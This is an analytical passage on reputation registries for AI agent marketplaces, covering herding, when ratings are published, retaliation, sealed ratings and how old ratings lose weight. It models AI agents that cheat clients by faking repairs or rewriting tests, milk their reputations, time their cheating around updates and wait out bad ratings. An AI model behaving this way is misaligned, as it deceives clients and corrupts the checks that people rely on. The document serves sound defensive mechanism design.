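Raters who see earlier ratings may follow them instead of judging the work for themselves, which is known as herding. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured it among people in an experiment on a news website where users voted on one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned about 101,000 new comments an initial vote in favour, a vote against or no added vote, so differences in quality could not explain the later results.

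A single positive vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote in favour and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. A negative vote attracted some further negative votes, but other users corrected it by voting in favour, and the final score was not significantly lower. If clients of AI agents behave the same way, false praise will do more lasting damage to ratings than false complaints.

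An early false rating can keep influencing later ones. Suppose an agent's work deserves a 6 out of 10 and its first rating is a false 10. Every later rater thinks the work deserves a 6 but reports the midpoint between 6 and the displayed average. The second rater gives an 8, the third a 7.5 and the fourth a 7.25.

| Number of ratings | Average if raters ignore earlier ratings | Average if they move halfway towards them |
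|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 6.04 | 6.45 |

Herding greatly slows the correction. After 100 ratings, the false rating still distorts the average about eleven times as much as it would with independent raters. The score also looks more certain than it should, because formulas such as the Beta score treat each rating as separate evidence. Showing raters the earlier reports also weakens peer prediction, because a rater may be able to earn the payment for agreement by copying them.

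Hiding earlier ratings until a rater has filed its own would prevent copying. This is easy with outside reviewers and automatic judges, which need only the job log and the rubric. It is harder with clients, because they probably looked at the agent's score before they hired it. The operator can still leave the score off the rating form and ask about specific facts, such as whether the fault is gone, so that the client's general impression of the agent affects the answers less.

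Judges that are language models may herd too, and the experiment by Margalit and colleagues has shown that names alone can change their scores. An operator can test for herding more easily in models than in people, because it can give the same model the same job twice. In separate sessions, it would show the judge the same log, once with a high score attached and once with a low one, and compare the judge's marks over many jobs. Repeated runs with no score attached would show how much the marks vary by chance.

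## When ratings are published

The timing of publication determines whether a rater can see the other side's rating first. It also determines how long a cheating agent can go on finding clients who know nothing about it. A registry can choose among these rules:

| Timing | When clients see a rating | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as the rater files it | One mistaken or vengeful rating takes effect at once |
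| Fixed delay | A set time, or a set number of jobs, later | A cheat keeps its clients in the meantime |
| Periodic batches | Together with others, for example after every ten jobs | An agent cheats just after a batch has come out |
| Sealed | When both sides have rated or a deadline has passed | An agent stays silent to hide a complaint until the deadline |
| After a large change | When the score has moved far enough since the last update | An agent cheats too little to trigger an update |

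### What a delay costs

In the running example, an honest job earns 3, a dishonest one earns 5, and one bad rating ends the agent's career. Suppose now that a rating appears only after the agent has finished k further jobs. An agent that has cheated once can no longer save its career, so it has no reason to do those k jobs honestly. It cheats k + 1 times, gains 2 each time, and then loses 3 on every later job. Honesty pays if

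$$2(1+d+\dots+d^{k}) \le 3(d^{k+1}+d^{k+2}+\dots), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d^{k+1} \ge 0.4.$$

| Further jobs before the rating appears | Lowest d at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.991 |

AI agents can finish many jobs during a delay of a few days, but working faster doesn't give them more reason to cheat. Suppose an owner values profit a month from now at 0.9 times today's, partly from impatience and partly because it may retire the agent before then. If the registry publishes ratings after two weeks, an agent with one job a day finishes 14 jobs in that time, and an agent with a hundred a day finishes 1,400. But the faster agent's next job also comes a hundred times sooner, which moves its d closer to 1, and the two effects cancel exactly. For both agents, $d^{k+1}$ is today's value of profit two weeks away, about 0.95, so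 both stay honest. Speed matters more to clients, because if an agent cheats anyway, perhaps after its owner has decided to abandon it, the faster one harms 1,400 of them instead of 14.

The effects no longer cancel if cheating lets the agent work faster. Rewriting a test takes much less computing than repairing a program, so an agent that cheats may be able to accept m times as many jobs. It then earns 5m in the time an honest agent earns 3, and a unit of profit at the end of the delay must be worth at least 1 − 3/(5m) today for honesty to pay. With m = 1 this is 0.4, as before, but with m = 10 it is 0.94. For the owner above, the longest safe delay falls from almost nine months to about 18 days, and with m = 100 to less than two days. A registry can prevent such a burst by limiting how many unrated jobs an agent may have at once. This also limits how many clients one agent can harm before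 the first complaint appears.

### Why waiting can help when ratings are noisy

Delaying publication can help when some ratings are wrong, although every delay discussed so far has made cheating more attractive. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* showed that unfair bad ratings of honest sellers keep a market below full efficiency. Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile*, asked whether publishing less often could recover some of the loss. In his model, every seller can do good work but chooses whether to make the effort, and ratings contain mistakes. The mechanism either publishes each rating at once or updates a seller's profile after every k transactions with a summary of the latest k ratings. If sellers earn enough on each transaction, the less frequent updates can produce more cooperation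 and a more efficient market.

Publishing ratings in batches helps because several ratings together are better evidence than one. According to *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, a University of Maryland research summary, batching reduces the effect of mistaken ratings and gives sellers a reason to put in more effort.

The running example shows how this works, although it is much simpler than the model. Suppose clients report every cheat but also give one honest job in ten a bad rating by mistake. If ratings appear at once and clients drop an agent after one bad rating, an honest agent lasts ten jobs on average. If the registry instead publishes ratings in pairs, and clients drop an agent only when both ratings in a pair are bad, an honest agent gets two bad ratings in one pair in a hundred, so it lasts 200 jobs on average. For an agent with d = 0.9, the value of an honest career rises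 from 15.8 to 28.8.

The agent could exploit the more lenient rule by cheating on one job in a pair. It would gain at most 2, but its chance of losing its career at the end of the pair would rise from 1 to 10 per cent. The extra risk amounts to an expected loss of about 2.1 in present value, slightly more than the gain, so the agent stays honest.

This works only if the agent does not see its first rating before it does the second job. An agent that has just seen a good rating knows that one bad rating cannot end its career, so it can cheat on the second job without penalty. The registry therefore has to withhold the ratings from both the agent and clients until both are in. It can explain them to the agent afterwards, but until then an honest agent with a faulty instruction will repeat the fault.

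Small changes to the example show several situations in which batches stop being useful. An agent with d below about 0.90 cheats on at least one job in each pair, whereas immediate publication keeps it honest once d reaches 0.44. If honest jobs earn 2.8 instead of 3 while the temptation stays at 2, even the agent with d = 0.9 starts cheating, so the result needs a high enough profit margin. If raters never make mistakes, there is no unfair punishment to avoid, and the pair rule only lets every agent cheat on one job in two without punishment.

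Two of the model's assumptions look doubtful for AI agents. Some agents cannot do the work at all, and holding back their ratings means more clients hire them before anyone finds out. The mistakes in a batch may also coincide, for example if copies of one model rate both jobs in a pair. If the mistakes always coincided, the honest agent's career would last 20 jobs instead of 200.

According to the University of Maryland, Dellarocas derived formulas for the best interval between rating updates and found several realistic settings in which updating after every transaction was too frequent. The best interval depends on how noisy the ratings are, and in an agent market the noise varies with the rater. If a hidden test reliably detects a fault, the registry can publish the result at once. A language-model judge's rating of how clearly an agent explained something is much noisier, so the registry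 can hold several of these ratings and publish them together.

### Predictable dates and triggers

If ratings are published on a fixed schedule, an agent can work out when it is safest to cheat. In the earlier case, clients report every cheat, make no mistakes and drop an agent after one bad rating. If the registry in that case publishes after every tenth job, an agent that starts cheating on the tenth gets away with one dishonest job, while an agent that starts right after a publication gets away with ten. Deterring cheating even then requires d to be at least 0.91, the same as with a delay of nine jobs.

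The registry can do better by publishing at random. Suppose that after each job it has a one-in-ten chance of publishing all the ratings it holds. Ratings still come out every ten jobs on average, but an agent can never count on completing ten jobs before the next update, and the threshold falls to 2/2.3, or about 0.87. Random dates also make it harder for an owner to plan an agent's retirement around the next update.

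If a registry updates a public score only after a large change, agents with the longest records can cheat the most before their public score drops. Under Cairn's formula, an agent with 20 perfect ratings scores 0.895, and two bad ratings reduce this to 0.83. If the registry updates the public score once it is off by more than 0.05, the second bad rating triggers an update. An agent with 100 perfect ratings can cheat five times without triggering one, because its score falls only from 0.976 to 0.932. The rule hides ordinary fluctuations, which protects honest agents from overreactions, but it also hides the start of reputation milking.

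A serious event can instead trigger publication. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines such a trigger with batches in a system for supervising language-model agents. A regulator's server collects signed records of what the agents do, closes a batch when it holds 128 records, and writes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the batch to a blockchain, so that nobody can alter the records unnoticed. The server calculates reputation scores itself and writes them to the blockchain only after a major change connected with an arbitration ruling or a warning of malicious behaviour. One confirmed case of fraud would then count immediately, however long the agent's record.

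In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the typical time from a full batch to a finished blockchain entry stayed below 174 milliseconds. This excludes the time needed to fill the batch, which is what matters for deterrence. If all 128 records in a batch came from the same agent, each record covered one job, and clients relied only on the blockchain, the agent could finish 127 more jobs before its first bad one counted, and the threshold in the running example would be 0.993. The tests measured speed and attack detection, so they do not show whether agents would take advantage of the wait.

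### Retaliation and reciprocal praise

When both sides of a deal rate each other and each rating appears immediately, whoever rates second can respond to the first rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for signs of this in *Engineering Trust* (2012), using about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. Both sides rated in 64 per cent of transactions, compared with the 49 per cent expected if buyers and sellers had decided independently.

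| Chance of leaving a rating | If the other side has not rated yet | If the other side has already rated |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 68.4% | 74.1% |
| Seller | 51.4% | 87.4% |

Sellers also tended to match the rating the buyer had given. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, but only 0.35 when the buyer did. A bad deal can annoy both sides, which would explain some correlation, but not why it depends so much on who rated first. Sellers were also quicker to answer a complaint. When a seller gave a negative rating, the median delay was 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer and 2.98 days after a positive one.

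Buyers seem to have understood that sellers might retaliate. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first. Klein and colleagues cite their earlier finding that negative ratings became much more common towards the end of the buyers' rating period, when sellers had little time left to respond. Other unhappy buyers probably didn't complain at all. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of eBay transactions, yet two thirds of the users in one of their samples had a perfect record.

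A seller may retaliate out of anger or for strategic reasons. Future buyers can see the retaliation in the seller's record, which may discourage them from complaining. On eBay at the time, the two sides could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw its rating if the buyer did the same. If fear of retaliation prevents half of all complaints, the threshold for honesty in the running example rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

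Responding to ratings is sometimes useful. Sellers on eBay often told a buyer that they had left praise, or would leave it in return for a rating, and this led to ratings for many successful trades. A registry that prevents such exchanges therefore risks receiving fewer ratings, and the missing ones may well be positive.

### Sealed or one-sided ratings

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible remedies. One was sealed publication, which stops buyers and sellers from reacting to each other's ratings. The other was to keep the open ratings but let buyers add a second, more detailed rating that the seller could not trace to a particular buyer.

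Two markets have used sealed publication. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept ratings hidden for 21 days and accepted none after that. Of the ratings buyers gave there, 18.7 per cent were neutral, negative or withdrawn, compared with less than 2 per cent on the American and German sites. Buyers rated about as often on all three sites, but Brazilian traders may simply have had more problems with payment or delivery. RentACoder, a marketplace for programming work, changed from open to sealed ratings in 2005, which allows a comparison within one site. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from an average of 0.62 to 0.21. The average rating did not change significantly, but programmers received fewer ratings.

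Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 192 students to test whether more honest ratings also improve the market. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a product, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0 to 100 per cent. Better quality cost the seller more. Everyone took both roles over time, so a bad rating received as a buyer could reduce later income as a seller. Because payment was automatic and buyers could not cheat, any bad rating from a seller was pure retaliation. Participants paid a small fee to give a rating.

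| | Open ratings | Sealed ratings | Open ratings plus a one-sided rating by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Change in efficiency | – | +16% | +27% |

With open ratings, the market's efficiency, meaning the share of possible gains from trade it achieved, was 47 per cent. Adding a one-sided rating raised efficiency by a statistically significant amount. The gain from sealing ratings was not significant, but each system had only eight independent groups of traders, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Both changes made buyers stricter. For the same quality and price, a buyer who left an ordinary rating was about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative than under open ratings. The difference came mainly from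 products of middling quality, since buyers complained about very bad ones under every system.

eBay added the one-sided detailed ratings in 2007. These are the star ratings that Klein and colleagues used to measure seller behaviour. eBay showed the averages only once a seller had at least ten ratings, because a single new one could otherwise expose the buyer who gave it. The ban on negative ratings by sellers followed in May 2008. Buyers' ratings still appeared immediately, so this change shows what happens when retaliation disappears but the timing stays the same.

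Klein and colleagues estimate that the change raised the average detailed rating from 4.706 to 4.764 out of 5. Ratings were so close together that this was enough to move a seller from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of the earlier distribution. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.090 and the others by 0.032. Most of the improvement came within five months, perhaps because sellers could fix many of the problems without much expense. In a sample of 470 complaints that buyers had made before the change, 43 per cent concerned poor communication and 11.5 per cent slow shipping.

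Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz tested sealed publication in a large experiment on Airbnb, where guests and hosts review each other (*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, 2018). In the control group, each review appeared as soon as it was submitted. In the treatment group, reviews stayed hidden until both sides had written one or until two weeks after checkout (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*). Sealing reduced both retaliation and reciprocal praise, which lowered ratings. It also led to more reviews, and they arrived sooner.

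That increase is surprising given the decline in the laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues suggest that people reviewed because they were curious what the other side had written, or wanted that review to become visible to others. On Airbnb, submitting a review was the quickest way to reveal the other side's review. The students in the laboratory rated in a single simultaneous stage, so paying the fee could not reveal the other side's rating any sooner.

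However, Fradkin writes in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market* that even with large samples, the team failed to detect any effect of more honest reviews on market outcomes. This does not necessarily contradict the eBay result. Klein and colleagues measured buyers' satisfaction with sellers, which can improve without people making more deals. eBay had also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all, whereas sealing reviews only stops sellers from using those ratings to retaliate against buyers who complain.

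### Sealed ratings between AI agents

Retaliation matters only to a rater that has a record of its own to protect. On eBay, about 65 per cent of traders in one sample had both bought and sold. AI agents may often have both roles too, because an agent that hires others for parts of a job is a client in one deal and a worker in another. A program can also retaliate within seconds and without fail, which makes its threat more credible than a person's. But an agent does not act out of anger unless it has learned to imitate it, so some of the retaliation seen among people may not occur.

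The simplest remedy is to let only clients give ratings. Ratings of clients matter little where a client cannot do much harm, for example because its payment is already in escrow. If clients can also cheat, by refusing good work or giving misleading instructions, agents need a way to warn one another, and sealed publication becomes more useful.

Bolton and colleagues point out that a seller can keep a bad rating hidden until the rating deadline by not rating the buyer. Under Airbnb's two-week deadline, an agent that does a hundred jobs a day could hide its first complaint for up to 1,400 jobs. A short deadline for everybody would be a poor solution, because a client may need days to discover that a repair was fake.

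The client and the agent do not need the same deadline for rating each other. A registry can require the agent to rate the client when it delivers the work, and keep that rating hidden and unchangeable until the client files its own. The registry can then publish both ratings immediately, without giving the agent a chance to retaliate. An agent that knows it has cheated could still file a bad rating in advance. This would be unfair to the client, but it would not discourage a complaint, because the client gets the same bad rating either way. The main disadvantage is that the agent rates the client before knowing whether the client will pay or make a false complaint, so it would need a separate way to dispute either.

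Curiosity probably will not lead AI agents to file more ratings, but a registry can instead require a rating before a job counts as complete. The registry would also need to check that agents do not give everyone the same rating just to finish the job.

### Connecting an act with a late consequence

All the thresholds above assume that the agent understands what it stands to lose. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover this from its own income, and a delay in publishing ratings makes that harder. Suppose it cheats on one job, works honestly on the next nine, and then loses its clients when the bad rating appears. If it blames the loss on its most recent behaviour, it wrongly learns that honest work drives clients away.

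Reputation makes learning difficult even without an added delay. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a donation game much like the one in the gossip experiments, except that the recipient publishes a number about the giver instead of a written message. That number affects how later partners treat the giver, and those partners' choices affect the reputations of other agents. A reward therefore reaches the learner through a long chain of other agents' decisions. One agent had to learn the game while the others followed fixed rules, including two from the leading eight.

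Four established learning methods, which estimate from experience what tends to bring higher rewards, failed whenever the right choice depended on the partner. They ended up treating every partner the same. The new method builds a model of how the other agents judge and respond from public observations. It then uses the model to calculate how a small change in the agent's own behaviour would alter its later rewards. An agent trained this way reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation.

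These policies were trained for a simple game and were not language models, and the comparison is between learning methods rather than publication dates. It still suggests that an agent may fail to respond to a reputation mechanism because it cannot trace the consequences of its actions, even if honesty would benefit it. A registry can make those consequences easier to trace by stating which job each late rating concerns and how much the rating changed the score. An agent that can read this information does not have to infer the cause from its income.

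A language model can also reason about consequences it has not yet experienced. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen about long-term payoffs, the results suggested that prompting can help. How far ahead a model can reason this way is a separate question. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents could read each message before the next decision, so the consequences came quickly.

The same game could test longer delays. Suppose the recipient of a gift gains five times what the giver gives up, the discount factor is 0.99, and an agent that refuses to give still receives its next j gifts before the others find out. Giving is then worthwhile as long as $0.99^{2j+1}$ is at least 0.2, which holds up to j = 79. If language-model agents stopped giving when the delay was only five or ten gifts, impatience could not be the reason, and they had probably overlooked the consequence of refusing.

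## How quickly old ratings lose weight

A registry has to decide how long a published rating should count. An old rating may describe an agent that has since changed, and an agent with a long run of good ratings can cheat for a while before its reputation suffers much. But if ratings lose weight quickly, a bad one soon stops hurting the agent that earned it, and good agents have to keep proving themselves.

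### Four ageing rules

Without ageing, a rating from two years ago counts as much as one from today. A window counts only the last M ratings and ignores the rest. Exponential smoothing moves the score part of the way towards each new rating:

$$\text{new score} = \lambda\cdot\text{old score} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{new rating}.$$

With λ = 0.9, a new rating has a weight of 0.1, and every later rating multiplies that weight by 0.9. Under a half-life rule, a rating loses half its weight every few days, whether or not new ones arrive. The table shows how much of its original weight a rating keeps under each rule.

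| Rule | After ten newer ratings within an hour | After six days with no new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No ageing | 100% | 100% |
| Last ten ratings | 0% | 100% |
| Smoothing with λ = 0.9 | 35% | 100% |
| Half-life of three days | 99% | 25% |

If a window keeps a fixed number of recent ratings, a busy agent can replace its whole record in an hour, while an idle agent's record never ages. With a half-life measured in time, an idle agent's record does fade, and a busy agent can't make its old ratings lose weight faster by collecting new ones.

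All of these rules have been used. Jurca and Faltings used a window of the last M reports for their software agents. They cited studies of eBay in which only recent ratings influenced buyers, and a theoretical result that unlimited records cannot sustain cooperation when mistakes occur. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used smoothing for GPT-4 agents that receive tasks through a blockchain, partly so that agents could recover from past errors. The system also smooths a separate score for each skill but updates it only when a task requires that skill, so an agent's score for data classification could be a year old and still look current.

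The original Beta reputation system aged ratings by their order, and a later version aged them by time period. Cairn, the service that Chard and colleagues built, ages them by elapsed time, halving a rating's weight every three days.

### Fading to neutral or losing confidence

Cairn halves the weight of an agent's good and bad ratings every three days but leaves the two imaginary ratings in the Beta score at full weight. An idle agent's score therefore drifts towards 0.5. Only new ratings can stop the drift, however often clients look up the score.

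*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a different rule for AI agents that vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base. Under this rule, the imaginary ratings age along with the real ones. The totals of good and bad ratings then shrink by the same proportion, so the average stays the same and only the number of ratings behind it falls. The table applies both rules, with Cairn's half-life, to an agent with 20 perfect ratings.

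| Time without work | Cairn's score | Cairn's confidence | Johnson's score | Johnson's score if a complaint then arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 0.87 | 0.955 | 0.913 |
| 3 days | 0.821 | 0.77 | 0.955 | 0.875 |
| 6 days | 0.723 | 0.63 | 0.955 | 0.808 |
| 12 days | 0.557 | 0.29 | 0.955 | 0.553 |

After 12 days the agent's confidence is below 0.3, and Cairn stops recommending it. A longer record does not help much, since after 19 days Cairn stops recommending even an agent with 100 perfect ratings.

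Johnson's rule is better for a good agent that is idle for a fortnight, but a client who sees only the 0.955 cannot tell that the evidence behind it is old. The voting formula has the same problem because it uses the average and not the number of ratings. As written, it lets an idle agent keep its full influence until its next result, although Johnson wants agents to have to stay active to keep it. In a simulation with 100 simple agents, weighting votes by reputation made the group's decisions 3.2 to 6.9 percentage points more precise. The simulation used a decay of 1 per cent per round (a half-life of about 69 rounds), and Johnson leaves testing other rates to future work.

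### One half-life for fast and slow agents

When a half-life is set in days, an agent's score depends heavily on how often it works. Suppose an agent does one job a day and always gets a perfect rating. Yesterday's rating counts as 0.79 of a new one and the day before's as 0.63, so the total never exceeds 4.85 ratings. Under Cairn's formula, this agent can never score above 0.72. An agent that does a hundred perfect jobs a day accumulates the equivalent of 433 new ratings and scores 0.994.

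An agent with one job a week does even worse. Its confidence never reaches 0.3, so Cairn would not recommend it even right after a perfect job. A good security auditor might work at this pace but would rank well below a busy agent that fails one job in four.

A half-life of three days may be reasonable for search tools and web services, which agents use constantly and which can change without notice. For slower work, a registry could set the half-life separately for each type of task, for example to the time a typical agent takes to complete 20 jobs.

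### How long a punishment has to last

In the running example, an honest job earns 3, cheating brings 2 extra, and one bad rating ends the agent's career. Suppose that clients instead refuse the agent for only T jobs and then treat it as before. Honesty pays if

$$3(d+d^2+\dots+d^T)\ge 2.$$

At d = 0.5, losing one job costs the agent 1.5, which is too little, but losing two costs 2.25.

| Jobs lost after a bad rating | Lowest d at which honesty pays |
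|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| All later jobs | 0.40 |

Most of the deterrence comes from the first few jobs the agent loses, because it discounts the later ones. The punishment must last longer if clients miss most of the cheating. When they report one cheat in ten, an agent with d = 0.9 stays honest only if it loses at least 13 jobs for each report.

A short punishment is much better for honest agents that receive unfair ratings. In the earlier example with one unfair rating in ten honest jobs, an honest career was worth 15.8 to an agent with d = 0.9. If the agent loses only one job after each bad rating, instead of its whole career, the value rises to 27.5, compared with 30 if clients made no mistakes. The agent still has no reason to cheat. For moral hazard, the best punishment is therefore the shortest one that still deters cheating.

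Adverse selection calls for more caution, because an agent that cannot do the work harms another client every time it returns, and waiting will not improve it. Johnson points out that many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may have no record of being punished. A registry could adapt the same protocol's stricter rule for knowledge entries that the group has withdrawn. An entry can return only after a waiting period and with new evidence or a substantial revision, and only a limited number of times. For an agent, the revision could be a repaired instruction or a new model that passes hidden tests.

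The ageing rule also has to let the punishment end. If clients reject any agent with a bad rating among its last ten, the agent gets no work, so no new ratings push the bad one out. A ban that looks ten jobs long is therefore permanent. Smoothing has the same flaw, but a half-life lets the bad rating fade even if nobody hires the agent.

### Why a complete record can wear out a reputation

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that clients are not always better off with a complete record when results are noisy. In its model, a seller deals once with each of a series of clients. The seller may be a committed type, which always does good work, or an ordinary type, which does whatever is most profitable. Clients cannot see the seller's type or effort, only past results, which are sometimes bad despite good work. The seller's reputation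 is the probability clients assign to its being the committed type.

The ordinary seller cannot keep this reputation forever if good work is not in its interest on a single job. If it always did good work, it would behave exactly like the committed type, so a bad result would not change clients' opinion of its type. Cheating would then do its reputation no harm, so it would cheat. It must therefore cheat at least sometimes, and a long enough record of its results reveals its type. The full proof also covers more complicated behaviour.

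A strong reputation makes this worse because a new result hardly affects it. Suppose a committed seller fails on one job in ten and an ordinary one on half of its jobs. If clients are 60 per cent sure that the seller is committed, one failure lowers their confidence to 23 per cent. If they are 99.9 per cent sure, it falls only to 99.5 per cent. Each small act of cheating therefore barely harms a strong reputation, but repeated cheating eventually destroys it.

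Cripps and colleagues accept that a patient seller can profit from its reputation for a long time at the start. Their result also depends on noisy ratings. If clients could see exactly what the seller did, cheating once would expose it, and the fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. For AI agents, this suggests that long records are safer when reliable hidden tests produce the ratings than when a language-model judge does.

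Hiding some of the past can help when ratings are noisy. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) studies a market in which a central mechanism records every result but shows buyers only a rating. A system with a finite number of possible ratings can sustain the seller's reputation after any history. Because the rating is coarse, buyers never become certain about the seller, so its next results keep mattering. Hiding information helps only if buyers think the seller might be committed to good work.

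Forgetting can also produce cycles of trust and exploitation. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz analyse clients who see only a seller's last K actions. If those actions include cheating, clients know that the seller is not committed to honesty, but trust can still return gradually because the seller has a reason to behave while it clears its record. Once the cheating is no longer visible, new clients cannot distinguish the seller from a committed one, and the seller can exploit them and restart the cycle.

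### Deterring cheats and informing clients

The right amount of memory also depends on the agent's patience. Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, look for the window that makes truthful behaviour optimal for the widest range of sellers. A simple version of the running example shows what is at stake. Suppose that an agent's income per job is 3 times the average of its last M ratings, and that cheating still brings 2 extra. One bad rating then reduces its income by 3/M on each of the next M jobs. The total loss is 3 however long the window is, but a longer window spreads it further into the future. Honesty pays if

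$$\frac{3}{M}(d+d^2+\dots+d^M)\ge 2.$$

The window can contain at most seven ratings with d = 0.9 and 85 with d = 0.99. A short window gives clients a poor estimate of quality. For an agent that succeeds on nine jobs in ten, the standard error of the average is about 11 percentage points with seven ratings and 3 with 85. If an agent is patient, or has its next job within minutes, one window can both deter cheating and inform clients. For an agent that is impatient or whose jobs are far apart, the registry may have to choose between the two.

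If accuracy were all that mattered, the choice would depend on how quickly agents change and how noisy the ratings are. When quality changes by small random steps, the best linear estimate is exponential smoothing, and the weight g = 1 − λ of each new rating satisfies

$$\frac{g^2}{1-g}=\frac{\text{variance of one step}}{\text{variance of the rating noise}}.$$

Suppose ratings have a typical error of 0.3. If quality typically moves by 0.03 between jobs, g, the weight given to the newest rating, should be about 0.095. If quality moves by only 0.003, g should be about 0.01, so the score should depend on a much longer record. A registry can estimate the rating error and the typical change in quality from its own data. *Optimal Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2018) develops a method for restaurant reviews that accounts for changes in quality, differences between reviewers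 and the influence of earlier reviews.

The score that makes agents work hardest may differ from the most accurate one. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2021) calculates the rating that maximises effort when workers try to impress future employers. This rating is a weighted sum of past observations, with weights that mean extra effort today can lower some later ratings. A score that rewards an agent for improving on its past work would have this property, since good work now raises the standard for later.

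Their rating is also the sum of two simple smoothing processes, each of which needs only its old score and the newest rating, so a registry would have to keep two running figures for each agent rather than one and publish their total. That total is designed to motivate the agent, so clients could not read it as a plain estimate of the agent's success rate. A registry could publish such an estimate separately, but clients who used it would weaken the total's effect on the agent.

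### How agents exploit each rule

Ageing greatly limits reputation milking. Suppose an agent has done a hundred perfect jobs a day for a year, and clients require a score of at least 0.8. The table shows how often the agent could then cheat and still qualify, if every cheat gets a bad rating. The half-life row uses Cairn's formula, and the other rows use plain averages or smoothed scores.

| Rule | Cheats in a row | Long-run share of jobs |
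|---|---|---|
| No ageing | More than 9,000 | One in five |
| Last 100 ratings | 20 | One in five |
| Half-life of three days | 94 | Nearly one in five |
| Smoothing with λ = 0.9 | 2 | About one in seven |

As the last column shows, an agent that mixes good and bad work can cheat indefinitely under every ageing rule, because new good ratings offset the bad ones. Fast smoothing reduces how often it can cheat, because each bad rating moves the score further, but it also harms honest agents. An honest agent that succeeds nine times in ten would score below 0.8 about one time in twelve under this smoothing, compared with less than one time in a thousand with a window of 100.

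An agent can also wait for its bad ratings to fade. Under Cairn's formula, an agent with 20 of the worst possible ratings scores 0.105. If it does nothing, its score rises to 0.277 after six days and 0.443 after twelve. The score never rises above 0.5 this way, but the agent looks more and more like a newcomer. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, this drift kept bringing camouflaged agents back into use after the scorer had flagged them. These agents followed a fixed program, so the ageing rule caused the cycle, not any strategy. An agent that planned its returns could probably do more damage.

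Under Johnson's rule, an agent can't raise its score by staying idle, but waiting still makes the score easier to repair. An agent with 20 complaints and no good ratings scores 0.045, and two good ratings raise this only to 0.125. If the agent first waits for four half-lives, the same two ratings raise its score to 0.61.

With a window of 20 ratings, an agent that cheats on a $500 job can push the complaint out by doing 20 jobs worth $1 each, perhaps for a partner that pays it and rates it well. Under the other rules, the complaint stays on the record, but the new ratings still dilute it. Weighting ratings by job value, which Jurca and Faltings also suggest, would limit this dilution.

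The registry could also measure the window in money, such as the last $1,000 of work. The failed $500 job would then make up half of the window, and 20 small jobs would barely move the window. Confirmed fraud could stay on the record for longer than ordinary complaints, so an agent could not quickly wait out or dilute its worst behaviour.

### Reading a score from an old copy

When a score changes with time, a client that has saved a copy may rely on an outdated value. Chard and colleagues tested this with an agent that stopped working for a while. Cairn calculates the ageing whenever a client requests the score, but it saves the aged values only when the next rating arrives. Clients that requested the score saw it drift smoothly towards neutral, while those with a saved copy saw no change until the next rating, when the whole effect of the idle period appeared at once.

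The step can be misleading. Suppose an agent with 20 perfect ratings is idle for six days, and its score drifts down from 0.895 to 0.723. It then gets another perfect rating, which raises the score to 0.750. A client that saved the old score sees only a fall from 0.895 to 0.750 and may conclude that the latest job went badly. An agent that learns from its own score could make the same mistake and abandon behaviour that works.

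Chard and colleagues advise clients to treat each score as an observation made at a particular time and to request it again before acting. A registry could also send the good and bad totals with the time of calculation, so that a client could work out the current score without another request. To avoid confusing the agent, the registry could report the two causes of the change in score separately, as a loss of 0.172 from ageing and a gain of 0.027 from the new rating.

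### When the model changes

All the ageing rules assume that old evidence becomes outdated gradually, but an AI agent can change completely the moment its owner replaces the underlying model. The table shows four ways to treat an agent that had 100 perfect ratings before such an update.

| Treatment of the old ratings | Score after the update | Score if the next job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all (Cairn's formula) | 0.976 | 0.967 |
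| Reduce their weight to a tenth (Cairn's formula) | 0.821 | 0.772 |
| Delete them (Cairn's formula) | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| Keep the average, with a tenth of the evidence (Johnson's rule) | 0.990 | 0.902 |

If the registry keeps all of an agent's ratings after an update, the owner can profit from swapping in a worse model. If it deletes them, owners lose business whenever they improve an agent or fix a security fault, so they will put off updates or hide them. Reducing the weight of old ratings is a reasonable compromise. The registry could decide how much weight to keep by running both versions on the same hidden tests. It might keep most of the weight after a small change in wording, but very little if a new model fails different jobs.

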